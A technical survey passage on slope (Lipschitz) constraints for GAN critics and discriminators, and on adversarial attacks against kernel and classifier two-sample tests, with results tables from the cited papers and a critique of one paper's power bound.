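This is the same shift as for the random neuron, whose slope is also 1. At a budget of 8/255, the score can move by up to 1.74 for a 32×32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224×224 one.

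An attacker needs a budget of at least 2/√d to close a gap of 2 between the critic's average scores for real and generated images. That is nine brightness steps at 32×32 but little more than one at 224×224. However, the gap may also grow with image size. Enlarging images from 32 to 224 pixels per edge by copying pixels multiplies every Euclidean distance by 7, and therefore Wasserstein-1 too. The Euclidean distance an attacker can move an image on a fixed budget also grows by a factor of 7, so an exact critic would be as well protected as before.

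Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a classifier's output by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same decisions and is exactly as easy to fool. A known upper bound on the constant provides a certificate, which is a guaranteed minimum distance between an input and the decision boundary. For example, if a classifier with constant 1 changes its answer at score 0, an input with score 0.8 lies at least 0.8 from the boundary. For an ordinary network, computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and the easily computed upper bound is usually too large to give a useful certificate.

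Without a limit on the slope, training tends to increase it. Béthune and colleagues prove that as the cross-entropy loss approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant grows to infinity. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed near 99%. The original GAN discriminator minimises the same loss, but the generator changes during training, which usually keeps the loss from reaching zero.

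The limit also protects the dissimilarity itself. If an attacker moves every sample of Q by at most r, exact Wasserstein-1 changes by at most r. Pairing each sample with its moved copy transports the old Q to the new one over an average distance of at most r, and the transport with the smallest average distance cannot exceed that.

A similar argument works for a neural network whose estimate falls below the exact distance. For every critic with Lipschitz constant 1, the average score on Q changes by at most r, so the largest gap that any class of such critics can reach also changes by at most r. This bound applies to a retrained critic if training finds the best critic in the class both times. If training stops early, two runs can differ by more than r for reasons unrelated to the attack.

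### Limits on the weights

Weight clipping, the method used in the original Wasserstein GAN, guarantees a common slope limit, but that limit may be far above the network's actual slope. For example, a layer that connects 512 units to 512 others, with weights clipped to ±0.01, can multiply a vector's length by up to 5.12 if all weights equal 0.01. If the weights have the same size but random signs, the maximum factor is about 0.45. Over three such layers, the guaranteed limit is 134, while the random network's slope is at most about 0.09.

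Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, prove that a clipped ReLU network reaches the steepest allowed slope only if every weight is at its clipping limit, all weights after the first layer are positive, and each column of the first layer has a single sign. The best critic for Wasserstein-1 always reaches that slope somewhere, so the set of clipped networks almost never contains it.

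Spectral normalisation controls the slope more directly. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) divides each weight matrix W by its spectral norm σ(W), the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLUs cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so the slope of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' norms, which is now 1. The method estimates σ(W) by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, and one step per update is enough in practice. Spectral normalisation takes less computation than penalising gradients, and Miyato and colleagues found training more stable at high learning rates.

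The guarantee does not strictly hold for convolutional layers. Miyato and colleagues flatten each convolution kernel into an ordinary matrix and normalise that matrix. But a convolution applies the kernel at overlapping positions, so its true norm can differ from the matrix's by a constant factor. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for this factor, which is 2.94 for a 3×3 kernel on a 32×32 grid. Three such layers could therefore have a combined slope of about 25 instead of 1. Correcting for this factor still does not give a strict upper bound, although Serrurier and colleagues report that it works well empirically.

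The actual slope can also be far below the bound, because successive layers rarely stretch vectors in the same direction. In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) fitted small networks to a two-dimensional function whose best approximation has a slope of 1 in places. With spectral normalisation, the network's steepest slope stayed far below 1. Such a critic is safer only if its score gap has shrunk less than its slope.

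### Penalties on the gradient

A gradient penalty leaves the weights free and adds a cost when the slope is wrong. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* uses

λ E[ (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)² ],

where x̂ is a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one, and λ sets the strength. The target is 1 because a differentiable optimal critic has exactly that slope along the lines of the cheapest transport plan. Training pairs real and generated images at random, however, and not according to that plan.

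Petzka and colleagues show that the penalty can push the critic towards a slope that an optimal critic doesn't have. If the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated data are an equal mixture of two such distributions with means −1 and 1, then −|x| is an optimal critic, with a kink at 0. A smooth network approximating it should flatten out near the kink, but the penalty pushes its slope back towards 1.

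Their one-sided penalty removes this conflict by charging only for slopes above the limit:

λ E[ max(0, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)² ].

They compared the two penalties on CIFAR-10 with the same residual networks. The table gives the highest Inception Score reached during training.

| Penalty strength λ | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
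| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The one-sided penalty did better at every strength, though by only 0.04 at λ = 5. At that strength, the two-sided penalty rarely corrected slopes below 1, so the two penalties were nearly the same. Both gave worse images at high strengths.

Neither penalty guarantees a limit. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) describes the two-sided version as a soft constraint that controls the slope only at the sampled points. Most of those points are blends of two images, whereas an attacker starts from a single image. If a real and a generated image lie 20 apart, only about 1% of the points on the line between them lie within 0.22 of the real image, the distance a 32×32 image moves when every value changes by one step. Miyato and colleagues add that the penalised region moves as the generator changes. *Probabilistic operator learning*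 (2025), which uses a GAN to predict solutions of differential equations, likewise says that its one-sided penalty encourages the discriminator to respect the limit but does not require it to.

### Penalties that aim for a flat score

When the generator matches the real data perfectly, the discriminator should give it no direction to move in. A penalty with a target slope of 1 works against this, so many current GANs penalise any slope at all. The two usual penalties are

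R₁ = (γ/2) E_P[ ‖∇D(x)‖² ] and R₂ = (γ/2) E_Q[ ‖∇D(x)‖² ].

The R₁ penalty applies to real images and R₂ to generated ones, with strength γ. Together they limit how much small attacks can change the average score. If the average squared slope on a set is s², a perturbation within the budget ε changes the set's average score by at most about ε√d × s. This is a first-order estimate for the images in the training sample, and D can still be steep elsewhere.

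Training can fail when only real images carry the penalty, as Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) show in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. They trained small residual networks on digit images with 1,000 equally common types. With R₁ alone, training diverged as the slope on generated images exploded, and changing γ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. With penalties on both real and generated images, training was stable. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the discriminator memorising the real images and being flat around them, so that R₁ does not usefully restrict its behaviour elsewhere. The slope around generated images matters first to an attacker who wants those images to pass as real, so R₁ alone may leave the discriminator open to this attack.

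R₁ did work alone in *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026), which trains a discriminator to judge small patches of 1024-pixel images. The R₁ penalty on real images stopped the discriminator from overpowering the generator, which neither a lower learning rate nor spectral normalisation of every convolution had done. The paper notes that a discriminator that sees each image as many patches has little to memorise, which fits Huang and colleagues' explanation. The failure of spectral normalisation is harder to interpret, because normalising the convolutions may not have limited the slope of the whole network. The discriminator's standard design also includes instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of each image and adds its own factor to the slope.

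Adding noise to both real and generated images, known as instance noise, is an older way to smooth the score. Huang and colleagues cite a result by Roth and co-workers that, for the original GAN, R₁ approximates adding Gaussian noise of variance γ to the real images, and R₂ does the same for generated images. The error terms in this approximation cancel as the discriminator approaches its optimum.

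Actual noise gives a guarantee only if the discriminator also receives it when scoring images in use. Suppose that every input value gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Moving an image by a distance r then changes the average output of any discriminator with values between 0 and 1 by at most

2Φ(r/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For a one-step change to every value of a 32×32 colour image, r is 0.22. With σ = 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps of noise, the bound is 0.72, which is almost useless. With σ = 0.5 it falls to 0.17, but noise that strong hides much of the image. If developers add noise only during training, even this weak guarantee disappears, and clean images may lie where the discriminator has learned nothing, as Arjovsky and Bottou warned.

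### Searching for the steepest pair

A direct way to enforce a slope limit is to take two inputs, divide the difference between their scores by the distance between the inputs, and penalise the result if it exceeds the limit. Petzka and colleagues tried this with randomly drawn pairs of real and generated samples. It worked on toy data, but on CIFAR-10, training was very unstable and the results were considerably worse.

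Terjék attributes this to random pairs being far from the worst ones. The difference is large in high dimensions. If a critic's gradient at a 32×32 colour image has length 5, the slope in a random direction is typically 5/√3072, or 0.09. A test on a random nearby pair would therefore show no violation of a limit of 1, although the critic exceeds that limit fivefold.

Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization looks for the worst partner of each image instead. For an image x, the ideal partner is x + r, where r maximizes

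|f(x) − f(x + r)| / ‖r‖.

The penalty applies if this ratio exceeds the target K, which is 1 for a Wasserstein critic. Finding the best r exactly is too expensive, so Terjék approximates it in four steps:

1. Draw a random direction and move x a fixed distance along it.
2. Compute the gradient, at the moved point, of the difference between its score and the score of x.
3. Scale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the search direction.
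4. Draw a length at random and move the original x that far in the search direction.

The procedure is derived from power iteration. A smooth measure of the difference between two outputs is zero at r = 0, and so is its gradient. The matrix of second derivatives then determines how fast the difference grows in each direction, and repeating steps 2 and 3 with small displacements approaches the direction of fastest growth. A critic, however, has a single output, and the absolute difference between two scores is not smooth at zero. The search direction is then the critic's normalised gradient at the moved point, up to sign. The search is therefore close to a single-step attack from a slightly displaced starting point.

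In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the lengths ranged from 0.1 to 10 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. Spread evenly over an image, these lengths change each value by between a quarter of a brightness step and 23 steps. The penalty thus covers both invisible and obvious changes, and it applies to real and generated images.

The method also links slope penalties to adversarial training. Virtual adversarial training, a technique for image classifiers, finds the fixed-size perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities, then trains the network to change them less. Terjék shows that setting K to 0 and fixing the length of r turns his penalty into this technique, provided that the measure of change between predictions is a metric. With the same two settings, squaring the penalty and applying it only to generated images gives Zhou and Krähenbühl's adversarial regularisation, up to a constant.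 Their method penalises every change in score, whereas Terjék's penalises only changes steeper than a slope of 1.

Over ten training runs on CIFAR-10, Terjék's Wasserstein GAN reached an average FID of 12.96, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The figures he lists for the two-sided gradient penalty (18.86) and spectral normalisation (21.70) come from other papers, whose settings differed. When he trained the one-sided penalty in his own code, its best final FID was 15.42. This comparison is fairer, and his method's improvement is smaller but still clear. On 1024-pixel photographs of faces, his method did worse than the gradient penalty, with an FID of 14.65 against 8.69. He suggests that the existing code may have been tuned for the gradient penalty.

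Terjék's method also worked with batch normalisation, which makes a network's output for one image depend on the others in the batch. With batch normalisation in the critic, the gradient penalty's best Inception Score was 6.29, while Terjék's method reached 8.71.

The trained critic nevertheless exceeded its limit, with gradient norms settling at about 5 instead of the target of 1. Changing each value by one brightness step could then move the score by up to about 2.2, compared with at most 0.43 for a critic that kept to the limit. A critic trained with the one-sided penalty, at a strength of 0.1, had similar gradient norms, but the adversarial search found many more violations around it. This suggests that Terjék's method removed some steep spots that the gradient penalty missed. It does not show how well the critic would withstand PGD, and the search used in training is too similar to a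 single-step attack to serve as an independent test.

### Attacks on classifiers with a built-in limit

Serrurier and colleagues built classifiers meant to have Lipschitz constant 1 and ran adversarial attacks on them. Their networks use nearly orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors, and activation functions that sort values instead of setting negative ones to zero. These choices keep the slope close to 1 throughout the network, whereas ordinary ReLU layers under spectral normalisation let it fall below the allowed maximum.

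They train with a loss that combines the Wasserstein objective with a hinge term:

E_Q[f] − E_P[f] + λ E[ max(0, 1 − Y f(X)) ].

Y is again +1 for P and −1 for Q. The first two terms widen the average score gap, which also enlarges the certificates of correctly classified inputs. The hinge term penalises inputs that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

One test was to detect eyeglasses in 128×128 photographs of celebrities. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, and the attacks used 500 test images. The last three columns show networks with the built-in limit, each trained with a different loss.

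| Attack | Perturbation length | Adversarial training | Hinge loss | Logarithmic loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| Single gradient step | 2 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 87.4 |
| Single gradient step | 5 | 83.0 | 37.7 | 43.9 | 64.0 |
| PGD | 2 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 84.2 | 88.8 |
| PGD | 5 | 61.4 | 34.9 | 48.0 | 69.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 | 32.1 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 88.6 |
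| Carlini-Wagner | 5 | 13.2 | 29.5 | 32.8 | 56.4 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 2 is about 2.3 brightness steps per value. At that length, the combined loss kept accuracy between 87% and 89% under all three attacks, while the adversarially trained network fell to 32% under the strongest. The combined loss reduced accuracy on clean photographs by two percentage points. At length 5, it still did best under the two stronger attacks, but 56% accuracy is poor, because 38% of the people in the dataset wear glasses and always answering "no glasses" would be right about 62% of the time.

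A single step fooled the combined-loss network slightly more often than PGD did. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign, but here it has a plausible harmless explanation. If the slope is close to 1 everywhere and keeps its direction, the first gradient step already goes in the best direction. The certificates don't depend on any attack, so they would settle the question, but those for the convolutional networks rely on the approximate norm described above. The perturbations also looked different from the usual noise. To change the combined-loss network's answer, the attack had to draw something like glasses around the eyes or erase existing ones.

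The three networks with a built-in limit differed by as much as 27 percentage points under Carlini-Wagner at length 5, so the loss matters as well as the slope limit. Béthune and colleagues reach the same conclusion on CIFAR-10, where changing a single parameter of the loss trades accuracy against robustness. When that parameter was set to favor accuracy, a small network reached 88.2%. They also trained a network with a slope limit of 1 to 99.96% accuracy on photographs with random labels, so the limit does not prevent complicated decisions, though it may leave them with very small margins.

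The classifiers in these experiments sort photographs by content. Telling real images from generated ones is formally the same kind of problem, with two classes, but the real and generated distributions may be much closer together than the content classes. In that case, even a perfect certificate would cover only small perturbations.

### A good critic can be a poor detector

The exact Wasserstein-1 critic has the largest average certificate of any function with Lipschitz constant 1, if misclassified inputs count negatively, but it may still be a bad classifier. Suppose real data lie at 0 with probability 0.6 and at 3 with probability 0.4, while generated data lie at 1 with probability 0.4 and at 4 with probability 0.6. The function f(x) = −x is an optimal critic because its score gap of 1.6 equals the Wasserstein-1 distance. But it gives the generated data at 1 a higher score than the real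 data at 3.

With a threshold halfway between the two average scores, this critic is right 60% of the time, and no threshold does better than 80%. Another function with constant 1 gives +0.5 to all real points and −0.5 to all generated ones. It makes no errors, and an attacker must move a point by at least 0.5 to fool it, but its score gap is only 1. Béthune and colleagues prove that an optimal critic's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to that of random guessing even when the two distributions have no points in common. So the critic that best measures the difference between two sets can be poor at deciding whether one image is real, which is why Serrurier and colleagues added the hinge term.

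### Slope penalties in GANs of 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues' R3GAN combines R₁ and R₂ with a loss that compares the scores of real and generated images in pairs. On the digit images with 1,000 types, it produced every type, while the original GAN loss with the same penalties produced 693. On 256×256 photographs of faces, it reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN. Little of this improvement came directly from the penalties. In a shorter series of runs, the new loss lowered the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65, and newer network architectures lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues credit the loss with making training stable enough for those architectures. They justify the penalties by their effect on convergence, not on resistance to attack.

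One-step image generators adapted from diffusion models also use R₁. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) found that R₁ significantly improved image quality by preventing the discriminator from overfitting. It recommends giving R₁ a small weight because a large one may cause numerical explosion.

Exact gradient penalties take a lot of computation because training has to differentiate through the gradient itself. An earlier method, APT, approximates R₁ with random perturbations. Random directions are less of a problem here than for a one-sided penalty, which misses a steep slope if the slope measured between a random pair of points is below its limit of 1. R₁ has no threshold, and the squared change in score, averaged over many random directions, is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. *AgentGarten* (2026) computes R₁ and R₂ exactly but avoids the extra differentiation by extracting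 features with a fixed pretrained network and training only a small network on top of it.

*OSOR* (2026), a method for removing objects from photographs, also trains only small networks on top of a fixed one, but applies R₁ to the extracted features instead of the pixels. This takes less computation and may be enough to stabilise training, but it does not limit how fast the score changes with the pixels. That rate also depends on how steeply the features change with the pixels, which the penalty cannot alter because the network that extracts them is fixed. An attacker who perturbs the photograph can therefore exploit the fixed network's steepness even after the penalty has made the trained networks less steep.

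## Experiments: attacks on two-sample tests and tests trained to resist them

Most of the experiments above measured image quality because a GAN discriminator only has to be useful to its generator. A two-sample test is used on its own to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution, so an attack succeeds when that decision is wrong. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked six such tests and then trained a seventh to withstand the attack.

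### From samples to a verdict

Many learned tests start from the squared MMD,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and k is the kernel. MMD² is large when inputs resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble inputs from the other one. In the example with two outcomes, suppose the kernel rates identical inputs as 1 and the pair a, b as c. MMD² is then 0.08 × (1 − c). If a and b are images that differ by a faint tint, an ordinary kernel might give c = 0.99 and an MMD² of 0.0008. A kernel trained to separate the two distributions can push c towards 0, which makes MMD² a hundred times as large but also makes it far more sensitive to the tint.

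With n samples in each set, the usual estimate is the average of

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ)

over all pairs with i ≠ j. It is right on average, so it is sometimes negative when the distributions are identical.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) builds the kernel from a neural network φ. In the form that Xu and colleagues attack, the deep kernel is

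k(x, y) = [(1 − γ) exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖²/2s) + γ] × exp(−‖x − y‖²/2t).

Training sets the network's weights, the two widths s and t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1. The first exponential compares the network's features and the second compares the raw inputs. Since the kernel contains γ times an ordinary Gaussian kernel, the exact MMD is zero only for identical distributions, whatever the network has learned.

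A permutation test then sets the threshold. It pools the two sets, splits them again at random and recomputes the estimate, many times over. At a significance level of 5%, the test reports a difference if the original estimate exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones. If P and Q are identical, the original split is no more likely to be extreme than any other, so the rate of false alarms is at most 5% at any sample size. This guarantee requires the samples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution (*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, 2024). An attacker who perturbs one set breaks that condition. The perturbed samples may not be independent of each other, so Xu and colleagues use a wild bootstrap for the Gaussian and deep kernels, which multiplies the terms of the estimate by correlated random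 weights.

A developer trains the kernel on one part of the data and runs the test on the rest. The training objective comes from an approximation to the test power,

power ≈ Φ( √n × J − r/(σ√n) ), with J = MMD²/σ.

Here σ/√n is the standard deviation of the estimate, r/n is the threshold, and Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For large n the first term dominates, so training maximises J, the test criterion. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022) points out that J does not depend on n, so a developer can use a batch of 32 to roughly estimate the power of a test with 2,000 samples. If an attack halves J, the test needs four times as many samples to restore the first term.

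### Classifier tests as a special case

A classifier two-sample test amounts to an MMD test with a very simple kernel. Let f be the classifier's score, with positive values meaning "from P", and let the kernel be ¼ when f(x) and f(y) are both positive and 0 otherwise. The exact MMD is then half the difference between the shares of P and Q that receive a positive score. The classifier's accuracy is one half plus the same quantity, before taking its absolute value, so

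MMD = |accuracy − ½|.

In the two-outcome example, the accuracy of 60% corresponds to an MMD of 0.1. A variant of the test uses the kernel f(x)f(y). With this kernel, the MMD is the difference between the average scores on the two sets, as it is for a critic.

Both kernels reduce each input to one number, whereas a deep kernel can compare many features. Classifier tests usually train f on cross-entropy, which does not directly maximise test power. These differences favour deep kernels on clean data, but they are not reasons to expect deep kernels to be harder to fool.

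### Attacking a whole set

In the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, the attacker knows everything about the test, including the kernel's parameters. The attacker tries to make the test miss a real difference, but may change only the test samples from Q, each value by at most ε. The attack is PGD on the criterion J. It runs for 50 steps, starting with a step size of ε and halving it when progress slows.

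An attack on an image classifier can treat each image separately, but this attack has to optimise the whole set jointly. The criterion uses every pair of samples, so the best change to one image depends on all the others. Optimising them jointly takes a lot of memory when the set is large.

The ensemble attack minimises a weighted sum of the criteria of six tests: the deep kernel test, the two classifier tests, MMD with a Gaussian kernel of learned width, the mean-embedding test (ME) and the smooth characteristic function test (SCF). ME compares average kernel values at a few chosen locations, and SCF compares the sets at a few chosen frequencies. Xu and colleagues set the weights by hand for each dataset, giving more weight to tests that were hard to fool.

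The experiments used five pairs of distributions. "Blob" is a pair of two-dimensional mixtures of nine normal distributions, and "Gaussian mixture" is a similar pair in ten dimensions. "Higgs" compares particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons with collisions that don't. The fourth pair is real handwritten digits and digits generated by a DCGAN, and the fifth is CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. The budget was 0.0314 for the photographs and 0.05 for the rest. The table gives the power of each test under the ensemble attack. In the last column, a success means that at least one of the six tests detected a difference.

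| Data | Samples per set | Deep kernel | Gaussian kernel | Classifier accuracy | Classifier score | ME | SCF | Any of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 100 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian mixture | 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Higgs | 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Digits | 500 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
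| Cats and dogs | 500 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Without an attack, the deep kernel and the ensemble had a power of 1.00 on all five datasets, while SCF had only 0.39 on digits and 0.03 on cats and dogs. Xu and colleagues scale pixels to run from −1 to 1. If they also measure the attack budgets for images on that scale, the budgets are smaller than they look, allowing four brightness steps on the photographs and about six on the digits.

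The digits are the closest match to a GAN discriminator's task. There, the accuracy-based classifier test found a difference in 0.3% of the attacked pairs, while its false-alarm rate on two clean sets of real digits was 3.0%. So by this test's statistic, the attacked sets were more alike than two random samples from the same distribution usually are. A defender could treat an unusually low statistic as a warning sign, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary value instead.

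The ensemble's rejection rates also need to be compared with its false-alarm rate, which is higher than a single test's because the ensemble rejects when any of its six tests does. On digits, the six tests' false-alarm rates add up to 0.14, so the ensemble's rejection rate of 0.21 under attack is not far above what it might be for two sets from the same distribution. On cats and dogs, they add up to only 0.04, so the ensemble's rate of 0.43 under attack means that it still had some power.

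A budget of 0.05 is small for handwritten digits, where attacks on classifiers have used up to 0.3. Xu and colleagues warn against concluding that two-sample tests are more fragile than classifiers, since the attacks have different goals and test power is not comparable with accuracy. Power can fall much more than accuracy does. With 500 samples per set, a classifier test at the 5% level finds a difference when accuracy exceeds about 52.6%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% exceeds that threshold almost every time. If an attack lowers its accuracy by nine points, to 51%, the power falls to about 0.16.

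### What the power bound guarantees

Xu and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the power that survives an attack. Let J* be the best criterion that any allowed kernel could reach, L the kernel's Lipschitz constant, d the number of input values and n the number of test samples per set. Leaving out a term for the limited training data, their Theorem 2 states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

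power ≥ Φ( √n × [ J* − C₂Lε√d/√n × √ln(√n/δ) ] − C₃√ln(1/α) ),

where α is the significance level and C₂ and C₃ are constants. The guarantee weakens as the budget, the dimension or the kernel's steepness grows. The factor √d is just the ratio between the perturbation's Euclidean length and its budget per value, unlike the root-d growth of gradients at initialisation. A falling lower limit does not show that the power itself falls, so the evidence for the attack is in the experiments.

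The formula also wrongly implies that enough test samples will defeat any attack, since it divides the attack's term by √n. For example, the two normal distributions from the theory section have means 0 and 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can shift every sample of Q onto P's distribution. The test then has a power of 5% however many samples it receives, while the bound tends to 1 as n grows.

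The proof wrongly treats the attack's expected effect on the MMD estimate as zero, on the grounds that it vanishes as ε does. The attack can change each term of the estimate by up to 4Lε√d. The proof bounds how far the total change deviates from its expected value, and this deviation shrinks as the sample size grows. But for a fixed ε, an attacker pushes all the terms in the same direction, so the expected change can stay as large as 4Lε√d at any sample size. A corrected bound would need an attack term that is not divided by √n. More samples would then help only if ε is small enough to leave part of J* intact.

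### Sample size, dimension and partial knowledge

On the digits, the ensemble's power under attack rose as the test sets grew from 100 to 500 samples, but stayed far below its power on clean sets. Larger attack budgets, up to 0.2, lowered the power under attack further.

Xu and colleagues also varied the dimension of the Gaussian mixture. Its two distributions differ only in the relation between the first two coordinates, so a test that ignored the others would be no easier to fool in higher dimensions. But from 5 to 25 dimensions, the deep kernel's power under attack fell from 0.29 to 0.00 and the Gaussian kernel's fell from 0.61 to 0.00. ME was the exception, with its power rising from 0.50 at 10 dimensions to 0.76 at 25. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's weights, which they had set by hand and not adjusted for the larger dimensions.

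An attacker who doesn't know the kernel's parameters can train substitute tests and attack those instead. Under this attack on the digits, the deep kernel had a power of 0.56, compared with 0.09 when the attacker had full knowledge. The two classifier tests had 0.42 and 0.47, and the ensemble had 0.75. Keeping the parameters secret did little to protect the tests without a neural network. The Gaussian kernel had 0.15, ME 0.06 and SCF 0.00, almost the same as with full knowledge. This is presumably because these tests have few parameters to learn and two training runs give similar results.

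Perturbations also carried over between some types of test. An attack on the accuracy-based classifier test worked against the score-based one too, but the deep kernel, Gaussian kernel and ME tests kept high power. A mixed ensemble can therefore withstand an attack on one member, but it lost most of this protection when the attack targeted all six tests.

The attack does not depend on the exact comparison set either. It still lowered the power of the tests when Xu and colleagues replaced the samples of P with fresh ones from the same distribution. This matters because an attacker may not know which real images a tester will use.

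All these attacks target a fixed test. Xu and colleagues train each kernel on clean samples and let the attacker alter only the test samples. A tester who received all of Q from the attacker and split it at random into training and test sets would also train the kernel on perturbed samples. That kernel might detect the remaining difference or traces of the attack itself. The published experiments do not measure how well the attack works against a test retrained in this way.

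### Training a kernel on attacked sets

The defence follows the pattern of adversarial training. At each update, it perturbs a batch of Q to minimise the criterion and then adjusts the deep kernel to maximise the criterion on the perturbed batch:

max over kernels, min over perturbed sets, of J.

Xu and colleagues used one attack step in training and 50 in testing. The ensemble attack now included the robust kernel's criterion as a seventh term. The table also gives that term's share of the attack's total weight, calculated from their settings.

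| Data | Power without attack | Power under attack | Robust kernel's share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 1.00 | 0.19 | 8.6% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.61 | 0.00 | 15.8% |
| Higgs | 0.53 | 0.23 | 1.5% |
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.6% |

The image results are much better than for the ordinary deep kernel, which kept 0.09 and 0.19. A robust kernel could still tell the cats from the attacked dogs, so the attack had not made the two distributions the same, and a budget of this size does not by itself force a test to fail. This helps explain the earlier failures, since the ordinary tests had relied on features that were easy to change.

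The new kernel's robustness is less certain. Across the five datasets, the more weight the attack gave this kernel, the less test power it kept. Weight cannot be the whole explanation, because the criteria have different scales and the ordinary deep kernel failed on images with only about twice the new kernel's weight. But Xu and colleagues don't report an attack on the new kernel alone, which would have been a harder test. They also don't report a gradient-free attack, which would help rule out the misleading gradients that single-step training can produce.

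Robust training also weakened the test on clean data for the Gaussian mixture and Higgs. Xu and colleagues suggest that the perturbed training sets may have crossed into each other, leaving the kernel little to learn, and that robust training needs more data. Training on both clean and perturbed batches restored the power on the clean Gaussian mixture to 1.00, but the power under attack stayed at 0.01. On images, adding clean batches lowered the power under attack to 0.86 for digits and 0.84 for cats and dogs.

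They were surprised that robustness on images didn't seem to reduce performance on clean data, as it does in most adversarial training of classifiers. But they chose samples large enough for the ordinary tests to have high power, which may hide a reduction. At that size, a kernel could lose a good part of its criterion and still score 1.00. Smaller clean samples would reveal such a loss.

### Tolerating a few corrupted samples

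Statisticians have a different notion of robustness, in which an attacker may change some samples arbitrarily but must leave the rest alone. *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2025) constructs permutation tests that keep their false-alarm rate under such corruption.

A bounded kernel makes such a guarantee possible. Suppose that k lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for identical inputs, as a Gaussian kernel does. If the MMD is computed as the distance between the two sets' average features, replacing one of a set's n samples changes it by at most √2/n, however extreme the replacement. Corrupting r samples changes the MMD and each of its shuffled versions by at most r√2/n, so raising the threshold by twice that amount keeps false alarms at their stated rate. With 500 samples per set and 25 of them corrupted in one set, the threshold rises by 0.14, compared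 with a maximum possible MMD of √2, or about 1.41.

This allowance is useless if the attacker changes every sample slightly, because once r reaches half of n, the increase alone equals the largest possible MMD and the test can never report a difference. When the changes are small, the smoothness of the kernel limits how much they can shift the MMD. By the bound given earlier for Gaussian kernels, changing every value of a 32×32 colour image by 8/255 shifts the MMD by at most 0.17 if the kernel has a width of 10. With a deep kernel, the shift also depends on how sharply the network's output changes with its input, and may be far larger.

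A higher threshold also makes it easier to hide a difference, which is the goal of the ensemble attack. The test keeps its power only if the true difference exceeds the allowance by enough. Schrab and Kim prove that their kernel tests are minimax optimal, which roughly means that no other test is guaranteed to detect much smaller differences under the same corruption. They also found that their tests had much higher power than tests adapted from differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any one record.

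Sun and Zou (2022), in *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing*, study a third notion, in which the true distribution may lie anywhere within a given MMD of the observed samples. Their adversary chooses a distribution before sampling, whereas the ensemble attack alters samples after seeing them. Liu and Briol (2024) ask whether data come from a mild perturbation of a given model, and show that existing kernel tests for comparing data with a model are not robust under several common definitions of robustness.

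Random corruption can leave an MMD almost unchanged. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) added noise and watermarks to images of the digits 1, 3 and 8, and its MMD statistic changed by only about 0.004, even when the noise had the same standard deviation as the image. Noise that strong makes the two sets plainly different, so the result is better evidence that the test is insensitive than that it is robust.

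### Tests as detectors of adversarial inputs

Two-sample tests can also defend image classifiers. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images and tests each incoming batch against it. Grosse and co-authors proposed this in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) developed SAMMD, a version of MMD that compares features from the classifier under attack.

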